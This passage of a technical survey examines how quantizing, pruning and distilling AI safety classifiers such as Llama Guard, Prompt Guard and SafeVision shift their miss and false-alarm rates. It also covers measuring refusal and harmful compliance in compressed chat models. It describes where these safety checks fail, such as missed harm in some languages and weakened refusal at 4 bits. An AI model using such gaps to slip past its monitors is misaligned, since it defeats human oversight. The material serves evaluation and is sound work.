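A useless classifier can get a high overall score when one category dominates the test set. About 97% of the prompts in Gadzi Język, a Polish benchmark, concern crime. Górski and colleagues calculated that a program that labelled every prompt only as "crime" would score 0.910 on micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories. Bielik Guard, with tuned thresholds, scored slightly lower, at 0.903.

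The deployer needs both error rates because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) corrected a threshold problem that had made the first version of the classifier flag crime too readily. On real user prompts, the smaller model's false-alarm rate fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, and the share of its alarms that were real rose from 67% to 78%. But on Gadzi Język, where every prompt is harmful, the share it caught fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

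Most benchmarks also contain far more harm than real traffic does. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combines seven public benchmarks and makes each about half harmful, so that a model can't score well by flagging everything. That is sensible for measuring the two error rates, but accuracy or precision on such a set says little about deployment. If a share $\pi$ of traffic is harmful, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

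$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

The invented classifier from earlier would have 99% precision on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, although only one in twelve of its alarms was real when one prompt in a thousand was harmful.

The share of harmful items in the traffic can change which model has the lower overall error rate. Among the general-purpose models that Hu tested as moderators, OLMo-2-7B missed 54.1% of harmful items and flagged 9.8% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 8.7% and flagged 18.6%. If half the traffic were harmful, OLMo would be wrong on 32% of items and Qwen on 14%. If 5% were harmful, OLMo would be wrong on 12% and Qwen on 18%, although OLMo would still miss more than half of the harmful items. Reporting the two error rates separately lets a deployer calculate the overall rate for its own traffic.

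### Getting a score from a classifier that writes text

Re-setting a threshold requires a score, but a guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" gives only a label. The formula given earlier turns the logits of the two words into a probability. To get those logits, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (*Reasoning's Razor*, 2025) append the start of an answer to the prompt, stopping just before the verdict, and read the model's probabilities for the next token. If the classifier reasons before it answers, they let it finish reasoning and then do the same.

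How the score is calculated depends on the model's vocabulary. Ovalle and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens their software would accept as a violating verdict, then divide by the combined total for violating and safe verdicts. For Qwen3Guard, they calculate separate scores for strict and loose modes. The calculation has to be the same for the original and compressed models.

Storing the log-odds, $\log p(\text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{safe})$, is better than storing the probability. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which scores yes-or-no judgements in a study of AI agents, notes that the two rank items identically, but that probabilities cluster near 1.0 while log-odds keep near-ties distinguishable. For a guard that answers with one of two words, the log-odds are also each item's decision margin at a threshold of 0.5.

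Asking the model to state its confidence works less well than using its token probabilities. In Hu's tests, token probabilities ranked errors better for all six general-purpose models. Chegini and colleagues found that on several datasets, stated confidence detected no harmful content once they limited false alarms to 1%.

Sometimes a model returns no verdict. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, limited three reasoning models to 16 output tokens, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts because they used all the tokens on reasoning. With one of them, OpenAI's o3, half of simple harmless prompts got a valid score at 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed 117. Software that turns an empty answer into a default score would hide such failures. A compressed model that reasons at greater length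 than the original could also hit the limit more often, which would look like a change in judgement. Ovalle and colleagues count every unusable answer as an error, which is safe as long as the testing team also reports how many there were.

### Scores stuck at 0 or 1

Some reasoning classifiers give so many items the same score that the deployer can't tune the threshold to a chosen false-alarm rate. If 3% of harmless items get the maximum score of 1, a threshold of 1 flags all of them and a higher threshold flags nothing. The deployer can have a false-alarm rate of 3% or zero, but not 1%.

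Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by stopping a model at successive points in its reasoning and recording its verdict each time. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. By the end, the model's confidence was as high for wrong verdicts as for correct ones. Reasoning generally raised accuracy in their tests, but with false alarms limited to 1%, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful content without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

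*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) reports a more extreme case. Na built ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that gives a probability without reasoning, and compared it with a reasoning guard of 3 billion parameters. 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about 10% of its recall, so if it had caught 80 of 100 harmful responses at its usual setting, it would now catch about 8. Na tested only one reasoning guard, a competitor to Na's own system.

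Less reasoning can help or hurt detection. In Reflection's tests, at a 5% false-alarm rate, Qwen3.8-27B caught more harm in both requests and responses at low effort than at its highest setting, while GLM-5.3-Flash caught less at low effort.

When scores are stuck, the re-set threshold for a before-and-after test may not exist. The team can then compare the two models' written verdicts and report both error rates as they stand. It should also run the original model several times, because verdicts can change when the model reasons again, even without compression. When Na had the reasoning guard reason again about the same items, 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed. The team can also combine the scores from runs with and without reasoning. In experiments by Chegini and colleagues, this recovered most of the strengths of both.

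### How many errors the original already makes

Uncompressed guards make many errors. Hu ran four of them on the same items from six benchmarks:

| Guard | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |

Some of these figures understate or overstate how well the guards perform. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are harms it was not built to detect. WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one benchmark.

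Newer models do better on average, but they still detect much less when false alarms are tightly limited. The next table comes from Ovalle and colleagues. Reflection ran this comparison itself, on its own benchmark and mostly with its own safety policy, so its first place is weak evidence. The differences between the columns are more informative.

| Model | F1 on requests | Harmful requests caught at 5% false alarms | At 10% |
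|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek nearly matches Iris on F1 but catches far less harm when false alarms are limited to 5%. At a 10% limit, it almost catches up. Deployers therefore need to test at the false-alarm rate they plan to use, because results at a nearby rate can be badly misleading. Iris is itself pruned and distilled, so the other rows are a better guide to uncompressed models.

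A guard can also have a good F1 but badly calibrated scores. In the 2024 tests by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard was the best guard on jailbreak prompts, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

The baseline shows how often the model was wrong before compression. Even if a compressed Llama Guard 3 agreed with the original on every item, it would still miss about a third of the harm in Hu's collection. But some apparent errors are disagreements over policy. When Reflection had two language models check public benchmarks against its own policy, both rejected the benchmark's label for about 16% of items. The original and compressed models are scored against the same questionable labels, so these labels distort the difference between the two error rates less than they distort each rate.

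### Ways the test can mislead

- **Training overlap.** Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 items of one public benchmark in their own training data. Their classifier scored an F1 of 0.997 on it. A model is likely to have large margins on items it has memorised, so such a test would probably understate the flips. Searching for exact matches is a minimum, since it doesn't find near-duplicates. For a distilled model, the search has to include the distillation data.

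- **Compression or threshold data that overlaps the test.** Many quantization and pruning methods use sample texts to decide what to round or cut, and a model may do unusually well on those texts. The items for re-setting the threshold also need to be separate. Ovalle and colleagues chose thresholds on their test items, then checked by cross-validation and found changes of at most 1.2 points, but a smaller set could do worse. The threshold data must also contain enough harmless text. When Górski and colleagues fitted thresholds on Gadzi Język, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime.

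- **Different prompt templates.** Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" and changed nothing else. On XSTest, the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 97% to 33%. On a set of moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Converting a model to another format can change its template unnoticed, so the team should compare the exact tokens that reach both models.

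- **Different serving software or precision.** Ovalle and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-Safeguard at low and high effort on different software builds, and they warn that the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of effort. Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B at 16 bits on three benchmarks and quantized on the other four, and left it out of the main ranking. With 8-bit inference, even the other requests in a batch can affect an answer.

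- **Faulty reading of the output.** In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of pruned models, the program that counted refusals at first missed those written with a curly apostrophe. A person should read a sample of outputs from both models, including some that the software has marked as unchanged.

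## What happens to harm classifiers

Developers rarely publish both the false positive and false negative rates of a harm classifier before and after compressing it. They usually report F1 or accuracy, sometimes with recall. But readers can calculate a missing error rate from F1, the other error rate and the share of harmful examples in the test set, and doing so changes how several published results look.

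### A guard that fits on a phone

The first well-documented case is Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, the phone-sized guard that Fedorov and colleagues described in November 2024. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model. Of the compression steps described earlier, quantization-aware training saved the most memory, taking the pruned model from 2.1 gigabytes to 0.9. On Meta's internal test data, distillation gave an F1 1.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. (Fedorov and colleagues name the teacher as Llama Guard 2 in their introduction and Llama Guard 3 in their methods section.)

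Meta also has an unpruned 16-bit guard, Llama Guard 3-1B, built on the same language model. Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed guard has a higher F1 and a lower false-alarm rate than Llama Guard 3-1B in English and in five of eight other languages. The table gives their figures, with Llama Guard 3-1B first and the compressed guard second. The miss rates are estimates calculated from the other columns with the formula below.

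| Language | F1 | False alarms | Misses (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 → 0.904 | 9.0% → 8.4% | 11% → 11% |
| French | 0.939 → 0.873 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 10% → 17% |
| German | 0.851 → 0.847 | 6.0% → 13.5% | 21% → 17% |
| Hindi | 0.815 → 0.782 | 8.8% → 10.4% | 25% → 29% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 → 0.833 | 8.3% → 12.1% | 16% → 20% |
| Italian | 0.897 → 0.897 | 11.1% → 11.1% | 10% → 10% |
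| Portuguese | 0.798 → 0.844 | 10.8% → 11.2% | 26% → 19% |
| Spanish | 0.840 → 0.855 | 8.4% → 8.4% | 22% → 19% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 → 0.825 | 9.9% → 13.0% | 24% → 21% |

English improves slightly on both F1 and false alarms. False alarms stay the same in Italian and Spanish and rise in the other six languages. The claim about five languages is true only of F1, and only if German's drop of 0.004 counts as a tie.

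German is the clearest example of what F1 can hide. Its F1 barely moved while its false-alarm rate more than doubled, so the miss rate must have fallen to compensate. To find out by how much, suppose the test set has $k$ harmless items for every harmful one, and call the false-alarm rate $f$ and the recall $R$. Per harmful item, the guard then makes $R$ correct catches, $1-R$ misses and $kf$ false alarms. F1 is twice the catches divided by twice the catches plus all the errors:

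$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{2R + (1-R) + kf} = \frac{2R}{1 + R + kf}$$

Solving for recall gives

$$R = \frac{F_1\,(1 + kf)}{2 - F_1}$$

Fedorov and colleagues don't give $k$, so the table assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, $k = 1$. For the uncompressed guard in German, $R$ is 0.851 × 1.06 / 1.149, or 0.785, so it misses about 21% of harmful items. The compressed guard misses about 17%, but it also flags more harmless items, and lowering the uncompressed guard's threshold might have had a similar effect.

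The result is worse for French, where both error rates rise. No threshold can return both to their earlier levels, because raising the threshold to remove the extra false alarms would add even more misses. Hindi and Indonesian show the same pattern.

The assumed value of $k$ affects the size of these changes more than their direction. With two harmless items per harmful one ($k = 2$), German misses would fall from 17% to 7%. But the direction in every non-English row stays the same for any $k$ between about 0.1 and 2.1. $k$ cannot be higher if Meta used the same mix in all languages, because the Italian guard would then have caught more than 100% of the harmful items.

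These results don't isolate the effects of pruning or rounding. Meta trained the two guards separately from the same language model, so neither is a compressed copy of the other, and some of the French deterioration could come from differences in training. Fedorov and colleagues also give no test-set sizes or confidence intervals. The Italian figures agree to three decimals on both measures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The table can still help a deployer choose between the two products.

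But the compressed small guard has a higher false-alarm rate than Llama Guard 3 8B, probably its teacher, in all nine languages. The rate is 1.9 to 4.2 times as high, with 8.4% against 4.0% in English and 13.5% against 3.2% in German. Much of that gap probably comes from model size alone, because the uncompressed small guard also raises more false alarms than the 8B model in every language except French.

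### Llama Guard 4 at 8 and 4 bits

Red Hat ran a better-controlled test. In 2026 it published three quantized versions of Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety classifier for text and images. It quantized the finished model without retraining it, then ran the original and the quantized versions on the same 39 datasets with the same serving software. Any systematic difference should therefore come from quantization.

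All three versions come from Red Hat AI. Two store weights and activations in 8 bits, one as floating-point numbers and the other as integers. The third uses GPTQ to store the weights in 4 bits and leaves the activations at 16 bits. The last three columns count the datasets on which recall rose, fell or stayed the same.

| Version | Average F1 | Average recall | Rose | Fell | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
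| Original | 0.671 | 0.571 | | | |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.673 | 0.573 | 19 | 11 | 9 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.669 | 0.568 | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.665 | 0.563 | 8 | 28 | 3 |

Compression barely changes the average miss rate. At 4 bits it rises from 42.9% to 43.7%, but recall fell more often than it rose, by 28 to 8. If rounding were equally likely to raise or lower recall, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 800 tries. Some of these datasets share prompts, so the true chance is higher. The 19 to 11 split in favour of 8-bit floating point could easily be chance.

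Red Hat's model cards don't give false-alarm rates, and more than half of the 39 datasets contain no harmless items at all. For the rest, the formula from the previous section can be turned round:

$$kf = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1 - R$$

This is the number of false alarms per harmful item. Calculating it doesn't require knowing $k$. Because $k$ is the same before and after compression, any percentage change in $kf$ is also the percentage change in the false-alarm rate. The next table covers three datasets, and each cell gives the harmful items caught and the false alarms, both per 100 harmful items.

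| Version | Toxic Chat | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9 caught, 88 false | 78.7 caught, 34 false | 78.0 caught, 9 false |
| 8-bit floating point | 51.9 caught, 92 false | 78.7 caught, 36 false | 77.5 caught, 9 false |
| 8-bit integer | 52.5 caught, 88 false | 78.2 caught, 35 false | 78.0 caught, 9 false |
| 4-bit weights | 50.8 caught, 84 false | 78.0 caught, 33 false | 76.5 caught, 7 false |

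On Toxic Chat, the 4-bit guard has the same F1 as the original, 0.433. It catches about one fewer harmful prompt in every hundred but also raises about 5% fewer false alarms, and the two changes cancel out in F1. The floating-point version catches as many harmful prompts as the original but raises about 5% more false alarms.

On all three datasets, the 4-bit guard misses more harmful content and raises fewer false alarms, as it would if every score shifted slightly downward. XSTest adds little evidence because it has only 200 harmful prompts, and the 4-bit guard had just three more misses and three fewer false alarms on it. The pattern reverses on ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to chatbots, where the 4-bit guard caught slightly more abuse and raised more false alarms.

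The 4-bit guard's recall fell by about twice the average loss or more on each of five hate speech tests: from 41.9% to 37.0% on DecodingTrust's stereotypes, 48.1% to 45.9% on DynaHate, 66.7% to 64.9% on HateCheck, 47.4% to 45.7% on Hatemoji Check, and 31.5% to 30.0% on ToxiGen. Neither 8-bit version changed recall on any of the five by more than 1.1 points. On AdvBench Behaviors, where the original catches 93% of blatant requests, 4-bit recall rose slightly. One possible explanation is that the guard was already unsure about hate speech, so more items lay near the threshold. Testing this would require the guard's scores, which the cards don't include.

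According to DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning a larger general model, Llama 4 Scout, and then fine-tuning the result to classify harm. The "original" in Red Hat's comparison had therefore already been compressed once, and Red Hat's figures measure only the effect of the second compression.

Other developers publish even less. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter guard that keeps over 98% of its benchmark accuracy after quantization with GPTQ and uses less than a quarter of the memory. If such a guard started at 90% accuracy, keeping 98% of that would leave it at 88.2%. Errors would rise from 10% to 11.8% of items, an increase of almost a fifth, and all of the new errors could be harmful items that the guard fails to flag.

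### Rounding the cache of an image guard

Quantization can also reduce accuracy when it leaves the weights unchanged. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested an image guard built on a language model that can also process images. The model caches intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed to avoid recomputing them. The researchers stored this cache at 4-bit precision and measured accuracy on ten datasets.

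On the four datasets that mix many kinds of harm, accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 2.3 points. The six datasets about a single kind of harm moved much more:

| Dataset | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 395 | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| Violence | 11,073 | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| Self-Hang | 544 | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| Gunman | 1,310 | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Sexual content | 22,400 | 95.1% | 92.5% |
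| Weapon | 89 | 98.9% | 100% |

The improvement on weapons is one more image classified correctly. In return for these losses, the average time per image fell from 0.313 to 0.305 seconds. Xu and colleagues call the degradation slight, which is fair for the mixed datasets but hard to defend for pictures of cigarettes, where the error rate quadrupled.

Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, and most of these datasets contain both harmful and safe images. Self-Hang, a set of images of suicide by hanging, contains only harmful ones, so none of the roughly 24 additional errors can be a false alarm. They aren't all misses either, because accuracy here means choosing the right category, and SafeVision sometimes flags an image under the wrong one. Before the change, it put 82.2% of the Self-Hang images in the right category but flagged 88.2% as harmful.

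### Distilling a guard to run without a graphics chip

The most detailed public test of distilled guards is *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (August 2026). Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues wanted a guard that answers in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained six much smaller student models on those labels. The models meant for release were trained on the roughly 75,000 prompts whose licences allow commercial use.

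This is a looser kind of distillation than the one described earlier. The students trained only on the teacher's verdicts, so they couldn't learn which cases were borderline for it. The teacher ran in 4-bit precision to fit on a small graphics card, and any labelling errors this caused went into the training data.

The test set has 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, most of which were chosen because they look harmful. No teacher labelled it, so the scores measure correctness rather than agreement with the teacher. Every model used a threshold of 0.5. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report macro-F1 over seven categories of harm on three sets of harmful prompts: a development set, a balanced reference set, and a set with adversarial phrasing. The false-alarm rates come from the 600 harmless prompts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

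| Model | Parameters | Development | Reference | Adversarial | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8B | 0.545 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (backup teacher) | 1B | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM | 22M | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
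| Word-count baseline | n/a | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
| BiLSTM | 4M | 0.451 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
| TextCNN | 4M | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% (17.5–24.5) |

The macro-F1 intervals reach about ±0.03 on the reference set and ±0.02 on the adversarial set. Given these intervals, the stronger students roughly match the teachers on adversarial prompts. The teachers score higher on the reference set, though some of the intervals overlap there too.

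The models differ far more clearly in their false alarms. DistilBERT and MiniLM have nearly the same reference score, but MiniLM flags twice as many harmless prompts. The word-count baseline, which uses only the words and letter sequences in a prompt, has the best reference score of any student but also the most false alarms, flagging a quarter of the harmless prompts.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen student raises fewer false alarms than either teacher. Against the backup teacher the difference is clear. But the backup teacher labelled only a small number of disputed training prompts, and against the model that did the teaching, the student's advantage is 23 false alarms to 29, which is well within chance. The misses changed by more:

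| Model | Harmful prompts missed, of 5,761 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 1,520 (26.4%) | 29 (4.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,683 (29.2%) | 23 (3.8%) |
| DistilBERT | 1,319 (22.9%) | 62 (10.3%) |

The Qwen student misses 163 more harmful prompts than its teacher, so if anything it fails open. That gap is over three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DistilBERT learned from the same labels, but it misses 201 fewer harmful prompts than the teacher and raises more than twice as many false alarms. The teacher's labels alone therefore don't determine which way a student's errors shift.

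The students' false-alarm rates could also be higher on a deployer's own traffic than in this test. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues took the harmless test prompts from the same public datasets that supplied the training text, and the harmful ones from separate benchmarks. No test prompt appears in the training data, but the students were trained on harmless prompts of the same kind.

One training choice shifted the error balance more than anything else they tried. About two-thirds of the training prompts are safe, and a student that learns from them as they stand tends to answer "safe" when in doubt. To counter this, the team made mistakes on harmful examples count for more, by a factor of

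$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{examples outside the category}}{\text{examples in the category}}}$$

with a maximum of 12. A category with one example for every 49 others gets a factor of 7. When the team removed this weighting from TextCNN, the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 51% to 74%, and its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts dropped from 16.7% to 9.0%. They tested this with a single training run of one of the weakest students, but the effect is far too large to be noise. It also agrees with the earlier argument that the proportion of harmful examples in the distillation data decides which error a limited student makes. Someone who saw only the lower false-alarm rate might have taken the unweighted model for an improvement.

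The losses also differ by category. On the reference set, the teacher's F1 for self-harm is 0.684, the Qwen student's is 0.542 and DistilBERT's is 0.671. Self-harm is the rarest category in the training data, with about 1,300 examples, and the earlier work on image classifiers would predict a loss on rare harms. Rarity could therefore explain the Qwen student's drop, but DistilBERT was trained on the same examples and its F1 barely fell. DistilBERT's largest loss is on harmful advice, where it scores 0.309 against the teacher's 0.416. The reference set has only 100 self-harm prompts and 76 harmful-advice prompts, so the estimates of both drops are imprecise.

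The team then quantized the Qwen student to 8 bits, and its reference score fell from 0.503 to 0.467. That drop is about two-thirds of the gap between the student and its teacher, which is sixteen times larger. The result is surprising because deployers usually consider 8-bit quantization the safe option, and Red Hat's 8-bit versions of Llama Guard 4 support that view. da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the drop to borderline decisions crossing a fixed threshold. The quantized student also ran on different software, which could account for part of the drop. Macro-F1 doesn't show which of the two types of error increased.

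### Smaller guards and high AUROC

Two classifiers with nearly the same AUROC can have very different miss rates. Meta offers two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that detects jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* gives the larger model's AUROC on English jailbreaks as 99.8% and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate as 97.5%. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives 99.5% and 88.7% for the smaller model. The AUROCs differ by only 0.3 points, but at that false-alarm rate the smaller model misses more than four times as many jailbreaks (11.3% against 2.5%).

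Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* says the small and large models are built on different base models, so the small one isn't a compressed copy. The comparison still shows how little AUROC reveals about performance at a strict false-alarm limit, where the only harmless prompts that matter are the highest-scoring ones. The two models are closer in the share of attacks they prevent, at 81.2% for the large model and 78.4% for the small one. Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends the smaller model to developers with limited resources who work only in English, "despite a slightly lower attack-prevention rate". The difference may matter more to a deployer whose users would tolerate only 1% false alarms.

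IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* describes how the company pruned a finished 8-billion-parameter guard, removing about 30% of its parameters by alternating pruning with retraining on the original training data. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* adds that the team looked for redundant layers to cut. IBM calls the smaller guard's performance "competitive", which could describe either of the opposite shifts in the distillation study. Retraining on the original data should limit the damage, but it can also change the guard's behaviour, as quantization-aware training can.

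### Languages and groups of people

Changes in a harm classifier affect some people more than others. Wrongly flagging text in a dialect or language harms the people who write in it, and missing hate speech harms the group under attack. The Llama Guard 3 table suggests that these differences can be large. The compressed guard improved slightly in English, so it would have passed an English-only test, but it got worse on both kinds of error in French, Hindi and Indonesian.

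Red Hat's results can't show whether ordinary rounding does the same. Its model cards cover GuardBench's English datasets, but not its German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts, which number more than 30,000 in each language. Testing on those prompts would fill the gap with little effort. The cards also don't break down the 4-bit guard's losses on hate speech by targeted group.

The closest evidence on demographic groups comes from models other than harm classifiers. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) compares a teacher with its distilled student on the UCI Adult data, US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It measures the equalized-odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate. The student's difference was smaller than the teacher's between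 men and women (0.080 against 0.093) but larger between racial groups (0.490 against 0.431).

The student's true-positive rate rose for every racial group, but it rose more for some than for others, so the gap grew. The equivalent in a harm classifier would be a guard that catches more hate speech against every group while the gap between the best-protected and worst-protected groups widens. A few changed decisions could shift these results substantially, because the test had 2,000 people and a racial group needed only 20 to be included. If five people in such a group earned more than $50,000, changing the decision for one of them would move the group's true-positive rate by 20 percentage points.

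*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares compression methods in speech recognition by measuring how much longer some groups of speakers have to spend correcting captions. Removing half of the weights of OpenAI's Whisper model with Wanda, a common pruning method, widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers by 111%. Distillation narrowed the gaps between accents. The effect of quantization was between those of pruning and distillation, and it depended on the model's size and the exact recipe.

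Wanda removes weights that are small or that multiply small activations, so it may remove weights used for rare kinds of speech. The study offers this as a possible explanation but says that its data don't settle the question. The explanation matches the earlier conjecture about rare harms in pruned guards.

Evidence on quantization and bias in language models is more reassuring for guards, but only partly. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that quantization widened disparities between groups in the text that models write, but affected all groups about equally when bias was measured by the probability of "yes" as the first word of an answer. The second finding is more relevant to guards like Llama Guard, which also decide through the probability of their first word. Equal shifts in probability can still change error rates unequally. If a guard scores messages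 in one dialect just below the threshold and messages in another far below it, the same small increase in scores makes it flag many more messages in the first dialect.

### Which shifts recur

In all the well-documented cases, compression barely changes the average but causes a much larger change in some language, dataset or kind of harm. The larger change was in German and French for Meta's phone guard, in stereotypes for the 4-bit Llama Guard 4, and in cigarettes for SafeVision. A deployer can't predict from another guard's results where the larger changes will be, and has to test each category and language that matters.

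The direction of the shift varies. Rounding Llama Guard 4's weights to 4 bits without retraining made it miss slightly more harmful content on most datasets and mostly lowered false alarms where they can be calculated. This is the most consistent result available, but it comes from one model and one rounding method. The 8-bit floating-point version of the same model shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

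Guards that are retrained during compression have shifted more, some toward false alarms and others toward misses. Meta's phone guard raises more false alarms than the larger model in every language tested. The Qwen student misses more than its teacher, and DistilBERT flags more harmless prompts. This may be because, as the weighting experiment suggests, how heavily a developer penalises misses can affect errors more than shrinking the model does. For a pruned or distilled guard, it therefore helps to know what share of the training data was harmful and how the developer weighted it, as well as how many parameters are left.

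## What happens to refusal in chat models

AdvBench, a common test of whether compressed chat models still refuse, consists of 520 harmful instructions. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so a compressed model can look safer on AdvBench when it has only become more reluctant to answer anything. Conversely, a model that stops refusing harmless questions looks more helpful, but it may have started to answer harmful ones too. A test of refusal, like a test of a classifier, therefore needs to measure both how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

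Many studies measure only the first. They also disagree about whether 4-bit quantization weakens refusal, partly because they count refusals differently.

### Errors in counting refusals

The simplest refusal detectors search for phrases such as "I can't help". Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after compression. If a phrase detector catches 80% of the original model's refusals, the measured refusal rate is 48%. If the compressed model words its refusals a little differently and the detector catches only 70% of them, the measured rate falls six points to 42%.

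Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, put this into an equation. Let $r$ be the true refusal rate, $a$ the share of refusals that the detector recognises, and $b$ the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as refusals. With subscript 0 for the 16-bit original and 1 for the quantized model, the measured refusal rate changes by

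$$(a_0 - b_0)(r_1 - r_0) + r_1(a_1 - a_0) + (1 - r_1)(b_1 - b_0)$$

The first of these terms is the true change, shrunk by the detector's errors. With $a$ at 0.8 and $b$ at 0.1, a true fall of 10 points is measured as a fall of 7. If the detector has the same error rates on both models, the other two terms are zero, and the only mistake a better-than-chance detector can make is to understate the change. If compression changes those error rates, the detector can also show a change where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one.

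*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) reports that when a chat model kept only 30% of its cache of intermediate results, its refusal rate as measured by keyword matching fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, while the rate measured by a classifier stayed near its maximum. With a different method of choosing which results to keep, the keyword rate stayed at 98.0%.

### Eight small models

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models from five families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They ran each model at 16 bits, at 8 bits with LLM.int8(), which rounds weights and activations, and at 4 bits with NF4, which rounds only the weights. They gave every version the AdvBench prompts and the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

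The study's first refusal detector looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply. Two people then labelled 100 replies, and by their labels the detector had found only a third of the refusals to AdvBench prompts. The sample deliberately included two kinds of reply that the detector was known to miss, but it found only 60% of the refusals among the rest. A corrected version, which reads the whole reply and recognises curly apostrophes, found 80% of the refusals, and 80% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

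To estimate the true rates, the team sorted all 12,480 AdvBench replies into four groups by whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether a small Llama Guard classified the reply as safe. The human labels show what share of each group refuses and what share gives harmful help. The last two columns below are averages of those shares, weighted by the size of each group at each precision.

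| | Refusals, corrected detector | Refusals, calibrated to human labels | Harmful compliance, calibrated to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 58.0% | 63.6% | 28.0% |
| 8 bits | 59.4% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 4 bits | 53.3% | 60.0% | 30.6% |

At 4 bits, refusal falls by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rises by 2.6. Measured with the corrected detector alone, refusal appears to fall by 4.7 points. About 2.6 of those points are harmful compliance, 1.0 are replies that neither refuse nor do harm, and 1.1 are refusals that the detector missed. Counting every lost refusal the detector records as a harmful answer would therefore overstate the rise in harmful compliance by about four-fifths.

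The estimate assumes that within each group the share of harmful replies is the same at 16 and 4 bits. If the share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear. The labelled replies put the difference anywhere between −23 and +31 points, which is too wide a range to show whether the assumption holds. The two annotators also agreed only moderately before they discussed their labels. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because WildGuard, a separate classifier, agreed with the corrected detector on the direction of the 4-bit change in refusal for all eight models.

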